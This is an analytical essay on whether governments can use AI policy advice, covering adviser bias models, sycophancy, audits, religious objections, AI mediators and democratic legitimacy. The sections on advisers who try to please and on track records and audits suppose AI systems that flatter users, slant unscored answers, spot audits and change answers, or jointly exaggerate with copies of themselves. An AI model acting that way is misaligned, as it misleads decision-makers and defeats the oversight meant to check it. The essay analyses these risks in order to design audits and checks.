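Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University tested whether experience of AI or information about it changes opinions on its use in government. *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public on use of AI* (King's College London, 2026) describes their experiment on more than 1,500 workers. Either a human manager or an algorithm assigned each worker to a task, and some got the better-paid task they wanted while others didn't. Each worker then rated eight expert comments, which were about fashion for some workers and about AI for others. The comments about AI were either mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable. Days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the workers said whether they would let algorithms replace people in decisions such as granting parole, placing police patrols and allocating food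 stamps.

Working for an algorithm made people less satisfied and worse at the task, but it did not change their views on AI in government, whether the algorithm had given them the good task or the bad one. The expert comments changed some of those views. Support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building rose by 12 percentage points after favourable comments and fell by 8 after unfavourable ones. Even workers who were sceptical at first became more supportive after reading about the benefits. The comments had little effect on views about using AI for parole and other decisions about punishing individuals.

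This seems to conflict with the findings on algorithm aversion, where experience mattered a great deal. But the earlier participants watched a model fail at the same task they were about to bet on, whereas an assignment to one online job is little evidence of how well an algorithm would grant parole. If people judge each use separately, years of satisfactory help from a chatbot may not make them want one advising the cabinet.

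The effect of information may not last either. Margalit and Raviv ran the experiment in early 2023, when only 15% of participants were familiar with ChatGPT. Republicans and Democrats held similar views at the time. Margalit calls the openness an opportunity, but "perhaps only a temporary one". The experiment's questions were also about replacing the human decision-maker, which goes further than giving advice.

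Americans are still generally unenthusiastic about AI. Luo and colleagues cite a recent poll in which 26% of voters viewed it positively. But Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports a survey by Hall and two other political scientists, which found that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics. The two figures are compatible, because nearly all the people who ask could be among those who view AI positively.

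Trust in a machine also depends on who would otherwise decide. *Ad Machina*, a paper on American partisanship and government by algorithm, proposes that people prefer politicians of their own party to an AI, but become more willing to hand decisions to an AI when the other party is in power. If that is right, support for AI advice would be strongest among the opposition's voters and would switch sides when power changed hands.

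### An adviser with an interest in the answer

So far, the only problem has been getting people to take sound advice. But a legislator who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has a good reason to hesitate, because OpenAI makes ChatGPT and may benefit from particular advice. The standard model of this situation, published by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in 1982, shows how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who knows the truth but wants a somewhat different outcome.

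Suppose a minister must set a vaccine budget between nothing and £10 billion. The right amount depends on facts that only the AI adviser knows, and the minister considers every amount in the range equally likely to be right. The minister wants to spend the right amount, but the adviser always wants £1 billion more, perhaps because its maker sells to vaccine companies. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the distance from their preferred budget, so missing by £2 billion is four times as bad as missing by £1 billion. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the minister can't check it.

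If the minister believed whatever figure the adviser gave, the adviser would add £1 billion to the true figure. A minister who expected this would subtract £1 billion, so the adviser would add £2 billion, and so on, so exact figures would become useless. A vague report can still be credible if the adviser says only whether the need is "low" (below £3 billion) or "high" (above it).

If the adviser says "low", the minister knows the need is between zero and £3 billion and spends £1.5 billion, the middle of that range. If it says "high", the minister spends £6.5 billion. When the true need is £3 billion, the adviser wants £4 billion, which is halfway between those two budgets, so it has no preference. It prefers the smaller budget when the need is below £3 billion and the larger one when the need is above that, so it reports honestly. A boundary in the middle, at £5 billion, would not work because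 the minister would then spend £2.5 billion or £7.5 billion, and an adviser that knew the need was £4.5 billion would want £5.5 billion and falsely say "high".

On Crawford and Sobel's scale, the truth lies between 0 and 1 and the adviser's bias is *b*. If the adviser has two messages, "low" and "high", the boundary between them is at 1/2 − 2*b*. A bias of 0.1 puts it at 0.3. A bias of 0.25 puts it at zero, so the adviser can't credibly say anything. Smaller biases allow finer reports, because the adviser can use *N* different messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The table applies this to the vaccine budget, using the most informative reports possible. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

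| Adviser wants to overspend by | Different messages it can credibly send | Minister's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| £0.1 billion | 7 | £0.6 billion |
| £0.5 billion | 3 | £1.3 billion |
| £1 billion | 2 | £1.8 billion |
| £2.5 billion or more | 1, which conveys nothing | £2.9 billion |

The model already assumes that the adviser knows the truth exactly, so a more intelligent adviser would not reduce the minister's remaining error, which comes entirely from the conflict of interest. For the dispute between Shulman and the sceptics, this means that an AI forecaster could be nearly worthless to a government that suspects its maker's motives, even if everyone agrees that the forecaster is superb.

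In the same example, a minister who simply signed whatever the adviser proposed would always set the budget £1 billion too high, which is a smaller error than the £1.8 billion that results from listening sceptically and then choosing. This is a problem for the idea that a human should always decide, but handing over the decision is sensible only if the minister is sure the bias is small. An adviser with a hidden bias of £5 billion would do more damage than having no adviser.

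The model also assumes a single conversation with a single adviser whose claims nobody can verify. Governments can change each of those conditions.

### Advisers that try to please

An AI can mislead people even when its maker wants nothing from them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more than its user and has two goals, accuracy and the user's perceived welfare. Because users prefer some conclusions to others, the AI has an incentive to tilt its answers towards what they want to believe.

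Users who don't realise that the AI is flattering them mistake the flattery for information. Their political preferences then influence what they believe about the facts, and people with different preferences come to disagree more about those facts. Users who do realise it can correct for the predictable bias, but they still learn less, because the AI's answers vary less than the truth does. Suppose a voter hopes that a tax cut will raise growth, and the AI says 70% when the real chance is 60%, and 65% when it is 40%. A voter who knows the AI is too optimistic can adjust for that, but its answers differ by only 5 points when the real chances differ by 20, and a little imprecision can easily hide such a small difference.

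In the model, better-informed users also get more informative and less slanted advice, so a minister with a strong civil service should do better than a citizen acting alone. The distortion is worst when what people want differs from what they already believe, contrary to the usual fear of echo chambers. A minister who badly wants a programme to work but suspects that it won't can therefore expect especially distorted advice from a sycophantic AI.

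Real systems may not produce the polarisation in the model. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested a moderately sycophantic AI, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear, and found that using it made people's choices less polarised. The paper suggests that this happened because the AI also raised considerations that users had neglected. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked points on the other side, so even a flattering adviser can moderate their view by mentioning a few. Users may also have discounted the flattery. They were more certain of their choices afterwards, which suggests that they found the conversations informative.

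Only 6 of 249 experts correctly predicted both that the sycophantic AI would reduce polarisation and that sycophancy itself would increase it. The reduction counts against the most pessimistic reading of Egorov and Sonin, though less polarised choices aren't necessarily better, since people can converge on a mistake. The central point of their model still stands, because a less flattering AI might have informed people more.

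### Track records and audits

The simplest answer to distrust is a good record. A system that answers thousands of questions about next month's inflation, by-elections and hospital waiting lists will soon have a record that anybody can score. By ordinary statistical standards, it takes about 350 settled questions from each adviser to distinguish one who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions from one who is right on 60%. An AI could make that many forecasts in an afternoon and then wait for the results, while a human adviser might take a whole career to make them.

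But the most valuable policy advice is about what would happen under each of several options, and a government carries out only one. Luo and colleagues' main point about validation is that ordinary tests of predictive accuracy don't work here, because nobody observes the outcomes of the policies that were not tried. Pilots can help where a government can try a scheme in some towns and not others, but nobody can pilot a war or a change of currency.

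A more capable AI system can build a good track record more easily, but it can also abuse that record more easily. If it can predict which answers people will score, it could answer those accurately and slant the rest. A weak system probably couldn't distinguish the answers that will be scored from those that won't.

Audits can test AI advice for slant directly. Egorov and Sonin show that an auditor can measure how much an AI's answers depend on the facts without changing the facts or even knowing them. The auditor varies the user's stated preferences and prior beliefs independently. For example, an auditor might ask the same question about a tax cut as four different people: a supporter who expects it to work, a supporter who doubts it will, an opponent who expects it to work, and an opponent who doubts it will. Comparing the answers shows how much the AI adjusts its advice to suit the user.

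This would miss a slant that every user receives, such as one in favour of the system's maker. An auditor could look for such a slant by asking how to regulate OpenAI, then repeating the question with the name of an invented company. Luo and colleagues add that whoever commissions a policy simulation should not control its validation, especially when they have an interest in the answer. The same rule would suit AI advice, and it would prevent both the company that sells the system and the minister who wants its support from controlling the checks.

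A highly capable system might recognise that four oddly similar users are part of an audit and change its answers. It could also help the auditor by backing its recommendations with evidence that people can verify, which removes Crawford and Sobel's assumption that the adviser's claims can't be checked. An adviser who wants a bigger vaccine budget will prove that the country needs £8 billion if it does, so the minister can refuse to pay for anything unproved. Capability helps here only if officials, or someone they trust, can follow the proof. A forecast that rests on thousands of weak clues may be accurate but impossible to check by reading it.

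### Rival advisers and partisan ones

A government can also ask more than one system. For example, two advisers might both know the right vaccine budget but want to spend £1 billion more. If the minister questions them separately and always adopts the lower figure, neither gains by exaggerating while the other is honest, because the minister will adopt the honest figure. Understating would only move the budget further from what they want. So neither has a reason to lie if it expects the other to be honest, even though both are biased in the same direction.

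The scheme fails if both advisers exaggerate together, because each then gets exactly the budget it prefers and has no reason to stop. Human advisers would have to agree to do this, but two copies of the same model, given the same question, may reach the same answer without any contact, so asking a second copy is a poor check.

Systems from different companies may also be too similar to check one another. According to Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), the five models that steered left-leaning Japanese voters to the Communist Party because of the sources they could retrieve came from three companies. A voter who consulted several chatbots to be safe would have found that they agreed and trusted the recommendation more, even though they all made it for the same bad reason. More capable models could be better at finding one another's errors, but only if they don't depend on the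 same sources.

Shulman's preferred answer is for each faction to have people it trusts help build and audit the systems. In Crawford and Sobel's model, this shrinks the conflict of interest. The table shows that reducing the bias from £1 billion to £0.1 billion cuts the minister's typical error by about two-thirds, even if the adviser knows no more than before. The danger, under the other model, is that a party's own system has a strong incentive to please the party, and its builders may regard the flattery as loyalty.

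Partisan AI systems would be most useful when they agreed. If the government's system and the opposition's system both predict that a vaccine programme will work, opposition voters have a strong reason to believe it, because their own party gains nothing from that prediction. More accurate systems should agree more often, provided that their makers haven't trained them to support the party line. But the opposition would rather not publish such a forecast, so somebody would have to make both parties question their systems in public.

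## Disagreement about values and religion

Even when the government and the opposition believe the same forecast, they may vote on opposite sides because they want different things. How much AI policy advice this blocks depends on how many political disputes are about values, and on whether the people who hold those values will bargain over them.

### What a forecast can settle

Suppose a health ministry wants to stop families washing the bodies of relatives who have died in an epidemic. An AI forecasts that the ban would save 1,000 life-years (extra years of life, added up across people) and that 100 families would have to bury someone without the traditional rite. Two groups accept both figures. Reformers count each breach of the tradition as a loss of 1 life-year, so for them the ban has a net gain of 1,000 − 100 = 900 life-years. Traditionalists count each breach as a loss of 20, so for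 them the ban has a net loss of 1,000. The ban has a net gain only for people who count a breach as less than 10 life-years. Rechecking the forecast wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups already accept it.

Some disputes that appear to be about values are about facts. Suppose both groups agreed that a policy would gain 1,000 life-years before counting breaches, and that each breach was as bad as losing 5 life-years. If the reformers expected 100 breaches and the traditionalists expected 300, the reformers would see a net gain of 500 life-years and the traditionalists a net loss of 500. An adviser whom both sides trusted could end the dispute by establishing the number of breaches.

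An official could find out what kind of dispute it is by asking opponents, before the forecast arrives, what result would change their minds. Traditionalists who count a breach as 20 life-years would accept the ban if it saved more than 2,000 life-years. Opponents who simply expect too many breaches would accept it if the number of breaches fell below 200.

An adviser can also look for a different policy. A ban that let trained staff in protective clothing wash most of the bodies might save 900 life-years with only 40 breaches. The reformers would gain 860 and the traditionalists 100. The reformers would slightly prefer the original ban, but both groups would do better than with no ban. Finding such a policy takes knowledge of how the infection spreads and of what the rite requires, and a highly capable system should have both.

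In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman argued that past conflicts over values involved false claims about the world. The divine right of kings depended on whether God had given monarchs a mandate. People who wanted to keep women out of a profession argued that women didn't want to enter it, but a ban would have been unnecessary if that were true. Shulman's best guess is that AI will lead people to largely agree on empirical questions. He expects values to shift as a result, and thinks no political, philosophical or religious system will remain intact.

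Shulman's examples come from arguments that are now over, which makes the losing side's factual claims look more important than they may have been. Someone whose argument collapses can look for another before changing sides. He also says that people have liked how society's values changed in response to better reasoning, but people whose values came out of those changes would naturally approve of them.

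Because people mix facts and values, it is also hard to have the public supply the values and an AI supply the facts. Futarchy, a proposal to let voters choose goals and betting markets choose policies, depends on a similar division. According to the essay *Democracy on Mars 3*, moral and factual considerations are so entangled in people's minds that a long conversation may be the most reliable way to find out what a conviction is based on. A voter who says that the burial rite matters more than anything may partly mean that she doesn't believe the ban would save anybody.

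The essay describes hypothetical AI advisers that would talk with voters about contradictions in what they want. Someone who wants both lower taxes and better schools could learn how far the two conflict and then decide how much of each to give up. The main difficulty, as the essay notes, is that nobody has a clear way to tell whether an adviser is helping a person face a contradiction or persuading them to adopt a new view.

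### Trading across issues

Groups that disagree about values seldom care equally about every issue, so an adviser can look for trades. In the table, issue X is whether to let shops open on the traditional day of rest, and issue Y is whether to give public money to religious schools. Each group scores the two measures on its own scale.

| | Reformers | Traditionalists |
|---|---|---|
| X: shops open on the day of rest | +9 | −4 |
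| Y: public money for religious schools | −3 | +8 |
| Both together | +6 | +4 |

If each group can veto what it dislikes, both measures fail when the legislature votes on them separately. They pass as a package, without either group changing its values, because each group's total is positive. Nobody has to decide whether the reformers' 9 is worth more than the traditionalists' 8.

Politicians have long made deals like this, but they can consider only a few combinations of measures. Forty measures that can each be included or left out make more than a trillion possible packages. A machine with accurate information about each group's priorities could search them far more thoroughly than a party's negotiators could.

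The groups have a reason to mislead the adviser, though. If the traditionalists say that open shops would mean a loss of 7 for them, the package still appears to leave them with a gain of 1, and they may get something extra for agreeing. If they say 9, the package appears to leave them with a loss of 1, and the adviser may drop a deal that would help everyone. The groups also have to trust each other to keep the bargain. If the reformers cancel the school money once the shops have opened, the traditionalists are left with a loss of 4.

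### When an offer makes things worse

The trade also assumes that the traditionalists can put a number on a lost day of rest. If the day of rest is a sacred value for them, one they refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods, then its loss can't be scored as −4, and the package fails however much they value the school money.

Offering people benefits in exchange for a compromise can increase their opposition to it. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments on hypothetical peace deals with 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues, but some rejected any trade for peace, however much it would benefit their people. The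 researchers called this group moral absolutists. They made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. The table gives one deal for each group.

| Group | Basic deal | Version with an added benefit | Version with a symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
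| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right of return | The United States and European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

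People who weren't absolutists opposed the deal less when it included an added benefit, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent resistance. The benefit wasn't always money, and one version promised settlers a life of peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism. Good forecasts may therefore fail to win over religious opponents, because an official who answers their objection with the number of lives a policy would save may appear to be making the same kind of offer.

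Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Under the settlers' basic deal, Israel already would take in no refugees, so the settlers gained nothing material when Palestinians gave up the claim to return. Yet across the experiments with absolutist settlers, such concessions cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters. Israeli concessions roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. The participants didn't think these deals were any more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the outcome can't explain the change.

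Two men close to the conflict described something similar in interviews in June 2006. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said that if Israel apologised for what happened to Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, said Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state.

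The deals were hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by saying that no price would be high enough. Earlier laboratory research, mostly with North American students, found that people who claimed absolute values were quite good at compromising on them, and some psychologists concluded that such values were only "pseudosacred". Ginges and colleagues showed that people in a real conflict react differently to an offer. They couldn't show how long those people would hold out against a deal that their leaders had signed, and people who are less angry after a symbolic concession may still reject the deal.

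These values don't have to start out religious. Atran wrote in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) that offers of money or safety also backfired over issues that had no religious meaning at first, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. If an ordinary preference can become a sacred value during a long dispute, advice that would have led to a bargain early on may later be taken as an insult. Resistance that at first only delays adoption could then end up blocking it.

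Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* suggests that reframing a dispute can overcome some of these barriers. A highly capable system might be very good at finding the words or gesture an opponent most wants. But a symbolic concession seems to work because the side making it gives up something it holds dear, and an adviser can't make that sacrifice for anyone. An apology may also lose much of its value once people learn that a machine chose the wording to lower their resistance.

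### Objecting to the advice or to the machine

A religious objection may concern what an AI recommends or the fact that a machine is recommending it. One way to tell is to ask whether the objector would accept the same advice from a respected human adviser. If so, the objection is to the machine's role. A Catholic bishop, however, would reject a proposal to fund abortions whether it came from an economist or a computer, because he objects to abortion itself.

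Most of what religious authorities have said about AI judgement concerns the machine itself. In *Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican accepted that AI can help experts combine knowledge from many fields. But it insisted that only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences, and that responsibility for decisions made with AI must ultimately rest with the humans who make them. Quoting Pope Francis, it distinguished a machine's technical choice among possibilities from the human capacity to decide in the heart. It also warned against relying too much on AI for decisions and against believing that technology alone can solve all the world's problems.

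None of this forbids a minister from following an AI's recommendation, as long as the minister makes the decision and answers for the result. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, set a stricter rule in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the time of AI, which he signed on 15 May 2026 (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reports that he declared it "not permissible" to entrust irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems. A general who let an AI system make such a decision would break this rule even if the system made fewer mistakes than people do.

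In 2019, American evangelicals had taken a similar position in a statement of principles organised by the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. The signatories approved of using AI to inform moral decisions but denied that people could hand their moral accountability to it.

Muslim authorities have faced the question in a more practical form, because believers already ask machines for fatwas, which are scholars' answers to questions of Islamic law. Koutoub Moustapha Sano, who heads the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, told a workshop in Singapore in June 2025 that AI could speed up research, compile religious texts and connect legal maxims to new situations. But he also said that AI is not qualified for *ijtihad*, or independent legal reasoning, and can't properly weigh conflicting evidence, according to the academy's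 *Secretary General Emphasizes Importance of Harnessing AI in Contemporary Fatwa Issuance*. He would allow only qualified scholars to issue fatwas.

Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, has called it religiously impermissible to rely solely on AI to interpret the Qur'an, as Ata reports in *Why Egypt’s Grand Mufti says AI cannot interpret the Quran*. Yet he supports Haseen, a platform that explains general rules and scholars' views. He explains in Sada El-Balad's news report *منصة «حصين» ليست بديلًا عن المفتي* that a mufti has to question the person asking and understand their psychological, social and economic circumstances. Haseen therefore passes complicated personal cases, including inheritance disputes, to a human.

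Qatar has a similar arrangement. Its Fatwa Chat service answers questions over WhatsApp and Telegram from a database of more than 400,000 verified fatwas, and can refer new and complex questions to human muftis, according to IslamOnline's *Katara Tech Forum 2026*. If the software decides which questions are new, it is already making a judgement. Qatar's religious affairs ministry also presented a project that uses AI to score Friday sermons on nine criteria, such as the strength of their textual evidence. Officials describe it as a way to help preachers improve, but it also means that software evaluates the clergy.

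Better AI would resolve some of these objections. Sano's point about weighing evidence could become false, and the Vatican wrote only that AI can't "currently" replicate moral discernment. But the claim that only a human being can answer to God for a decision would stand even if AI were always right.

In a famous story from the Babylonian Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagreed with the other sages about whether an oven was ritually pure. After he called on several miracles to support him, a voice from heaven declared that the law agreed with him. Rabbi Joshua replied with a verse from Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stood. Although the story is about revelation rather than AI, the sages refused to let an adviser who was always right decide the law, and any AI that a company builds will probably be less reliable.

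Objections to AI giving policy advice may be easier to accommodate than objections to the policy itself, because a human makes the decision anyway. A minister, judge or mufti can examine the recommendation and take responsibility for it. Their examination may become a formality, as with the imagined official who approves 999 of every 1,000 tender decisions, but the advice would still be adopted. A bishop who objects to the policy itself would still object after a human had approved it. But religious authorities don't speak for all their followers, and many believers vote against their own church's teaching.

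### How long values last

A value that no argument can shift today may still weaken in twenty years, though American opinion has changed much faster on some issues than on others. Gallup found that support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. Opinion on abortion changed more slowly. In 1975, 54% of Americans told Gallup that it should be legal only under certain circumstances, and about half still said so in 2022. Over the same period, the share who wanted it legal under any circumstances grew from 21% to about a third, or about 0.3 points a year.

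The difference between factual and moral disputes may partly explain this. Some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that it would harm children or weaken marriage, and after Massachusetts allowed it in 2004, people could compare those predictions with what happened. Many people also learned that a friend or relative was gay. Much of the abortion dispute concerns the moral status of a foetus, which no forecast can establish. But explanations are easy to find in hindsight. In 1996, when nearly three-quarters of Americans did not favour same-sex marriage, views on it would have looked like a good example of values that wouldn't change.

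Policy can also change without a change in public opinion. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion, and several states soon banned nearly all abortions, although opinion had changed little for decades. Supporters of a recommendation can therefore get it adopted despite a stable division of opinion if they control the institution that decides, though their opponents may reverse it later.

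Over much longer periods, some populations hold on to their customs more than others. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tried to explain why in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). They started from the idea that tradition is most useful when the world stays the same. What worked for grandparents will probably work for their grandchildren if the climate is stable, but is less likely to if the climate changes from one generation to the next.

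Giuliano and Nunn used climate records to estimate how much the climate had varied between generations from the year 500 to 1900. In modern surveys, people whose ancestors had lived with more variation gave less importance to tradition. Their customs had also persisted less. For example, descendants of immigrants to the United States were less likely to marry within their own group if their ancestors came from more variable climates.

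If rapid technological change has the same effect as a changing climate, advanced AI could weaken some of the traditions that lead people to resist its advice. This inference goes well beyond the evidence, which compares populations after many centuries, and a minister who needs a decision before the next election can't wait that long. Some people respond to rapid change by holding on to tradition more tightly, and the faith-shielding AI that Shulman mentioned could help them do so.

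### AI as a mediator

An AI can also help opposed groups write down what they already agree on. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks a statement with broad predicted support, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

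More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, a real but modest advantage over the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Their groups were also less divided afterwards. The human mediators were fellow participants, and a professional might have done better. The system doesn't check facts, so a group could unite around a statement based on a shared mistake.

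Agreeing on a statement is also much easier than agreeing on who pays. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a later system, where AI agents represent people in a discussion and another AI writes the policy. The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions with simulated people about rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the simulated people's agents had already agreed, and the simulated people themselves were readily satisfied with the text.

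The researchers then asked the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. More for one now meant less for another, and disagreements appeared. They measured each simulated person's success by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, 20% of the money would go where that person didn't want it, and the match would be 80%.

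In nearly 6,000 such discussions, agents had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Speaking later also helped. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the four other models tested. A public process built this way could favour people who know how to instruct an agent or can afford a better one, even if everybody has the same number of agents.

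Anthis and colleagues also tested the method on 746 real people, comparing three ways of dividing an AI safety budget. Participants gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy, let an agent represent them among other agents, or joined the discussion themselves. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

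People also changed their own policy views more when they took part directly. Someone who sends an agent saves time, but may end up with the same opinions and a compromise they had no part in making. Even in the direct version, each person talked with four AI agents playing other people, so the experiment couldn't show whether real opponents' views would have moved closer together.

Evidence from conversations between people is also mixed. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Argyle and others in which AI suggestions during online chats made people feel better about political conversations but didn't change their views on policy. Such suggestions might still help a government that needs opponents to tolerate a decision they dislike, but they would help less if a recommendation couldn't be adopted without those opponents' votes.

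The budget task would also be a harder test for the Habermas Machine. Researchers could ask groups of real opponents to agree on a statement about an issue such as religious schools, and then ask the same people to divide a fixed sum between religious and secular schools. If they still agreed, the statement would have resolved part of their dispute. Groups that include people who refuse any trade-off would be the most informative, because a mediator that looks for widely acceptable wording may satisfy everyone else without reducing the strongest resistance.

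## Whether being right gives an adviser authority

The sages in the Talmud story overruled a voice from heaven without claiming that it was wrong. Philosophers make a secular version of their argument, which would apply even to an adviser that was always right. The argument is about legitimacy, which in philosophy means the right to decide for others. In surveys, it means people's belief that whoever made a decision had the right to make it.

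### Estlund's argument

The philosopher David Estlund gives the best-known statement of the argument in *Democratic Authority* (2007). He grants that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know better than others which ones they are. But he denies that this knowledge entitles those people to rule. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", and he calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

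A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority over them must come from something else. Estlund proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view among them. Someone who thinks his own race should rule the others has a disqualified view, so his objections carry no weight. But a view can be mistaken and still be qualified. Estlund argues that even if God spoke directly to the pope, it wouldn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

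The same reasoning applies to a highly capable AI system. Being right about every budget would not by itself give it authority over citizens who reasonably doubt it.

Estlund doesn't need to share the doubts. He wrote in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006) that it was enough that a reasonable citizen could have them. The essay was part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about extra votes for graduates or economists. Caplan disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He called "because I know best" a much better answer than "because there are more of us", and suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming what it was meant to prove.

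That suspicion has some merit. If people have to accept political equality before their views count as qualified, that requirement strongly favors democracy over its rivals. Estlund points out that some views must be disqualified, because otherwise Nazis could defeat any justification they disliked. But this doesn't show that he has disqualified the right ones.

Accuracy still matters in Estlund's theory. If fairness were all that counted, a coin toss would be as good as an election, since everybody is equally unable to change the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must hold a convicted prisoner even if the jury made a mistake, but only because trials tend to reach the right verdict. In his view, democracy has authority because it does better than chance and is the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures.

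### Advice that commands nobody

All of this applies to commands, and advice isn't a command. If an AI recommends a carbon tax and parliament passes it, citizens owe the tax because parliament passed it. Estlund says that people forming their own opinions about justice may use whatever sources they think best, even ones that others reject. A minister can therefore consult an AI that half the country distrusts, just as she can consult a priest. Good advice might strengthen parliament's claim to obedience, since that claim depends partly on how well parliament decides.

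Estlund's argument supports leaving the decision to humans, but it doesn't support an official who rejects a sound forecast because a machine made it. Sceptics who want to resist the advice itself have to show that it can turn into rule without anyone formally handing over power.

### Decisions that people can't follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making, even when the decisions are good. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what people can do within that system. He argues that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

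Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse. A program puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit next to kitchenware, and workers can't find anything unless the program directs them. The system wastes less and works faster than human shelving, and everyone understands its purpose, but nobody could now run the warehouse without it. Danaher fears that governments will drift into the same position, moving from systems that are easy to follow to ones that nobody can follow.

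He sets a fairly high standard for understanding. Taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors a program uses, though not every line of code. Knowing that it picks out likely tax evaders is not enough. This standard is hard to meet because some programs are protected as trade secrets, some learn their own rules from data, and each depends on many others.

Danaher isn't satisfied with human review either. If reviewers can't follow the system, they can't meaningfully check it, and if only specialists can follow it, power passes to the specialists. He also doesn't expect much from giving every citizen an AI assistant, which is close to what Hall proposes with his automated delegates. Danaher's evidence comes from chess, where the economist Tyler Cowen reported in a 2013 account that strong players could handicap a human–computer team by second-guessing the machine too often. Citizens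 who likewise learned to defer to their assistants would get good results by not thinking for themselves.

Danaher nevertheless argues against simply blocking these systems, because underfunded tax agencies need the help and algorithms may be fairer than people. He discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that a privileged majority may dislike automated profiling because human officials are biased in its favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programs can copy human bias, but the suggestion is a useful warning that an objection to machines may protect somebody's advantage.

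*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes the link between opacity and illegitimacy, arguing that opacity does harm only when it leads to a breach of rulers' obligations to the public, and that algorithms may not have such obligations. But the minister who acts on AI advice certainly has them, so the argument helps AI advice less than it may seem to.

Danaher was also writing mainly about data-mining programs, which produce a score or a ranking. A present-day AI can argue for its recommendation in ordinary language, and a minister can check that argument and repeat it in parliament. That argument may not be what produced the recommendation, but if it is sound, citizens have something to examine and dispute.

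### When advice becomes rule

Whether a system advises or decides depends on whether the official can say no. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, illustrates this with *State v. Loomis* (2016). The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime, as long as they received warnings about its limitations and did not let it determine the sentence. Rost thinks this arrangement is workable because judges can still form their own view. COMPAS was not a strong adviser, since later research found that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers who had a little information about each case.

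If a judge's adviser turned out to be right in 99 of every 100 disagreements, she would still have full legal power to overrule the adviser but would hardly ever have a good reason to do so.

Rost argues that the usual checks on power depend on rulers and ruled being of roughly comparable intelligence. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can see the inflation rate, question the governor with help from their own economists, and eventually appoint someone else. If one check is weak, the others still work. If an AI system were far more intelligent than its overseers, the checks would weaken together because they all require someone to judge how well the system is doing. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools for inspecting AI might fix, from incomprehensibility, where people could see every step of the reasoning and still not follow it.

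Legislatures may also give power away deliberately. Rost describes a system that performs well in one field, so that legislators reasonably give it another, and then another. Each step is democratic, but together the steps leave the legislature with much less to decide.

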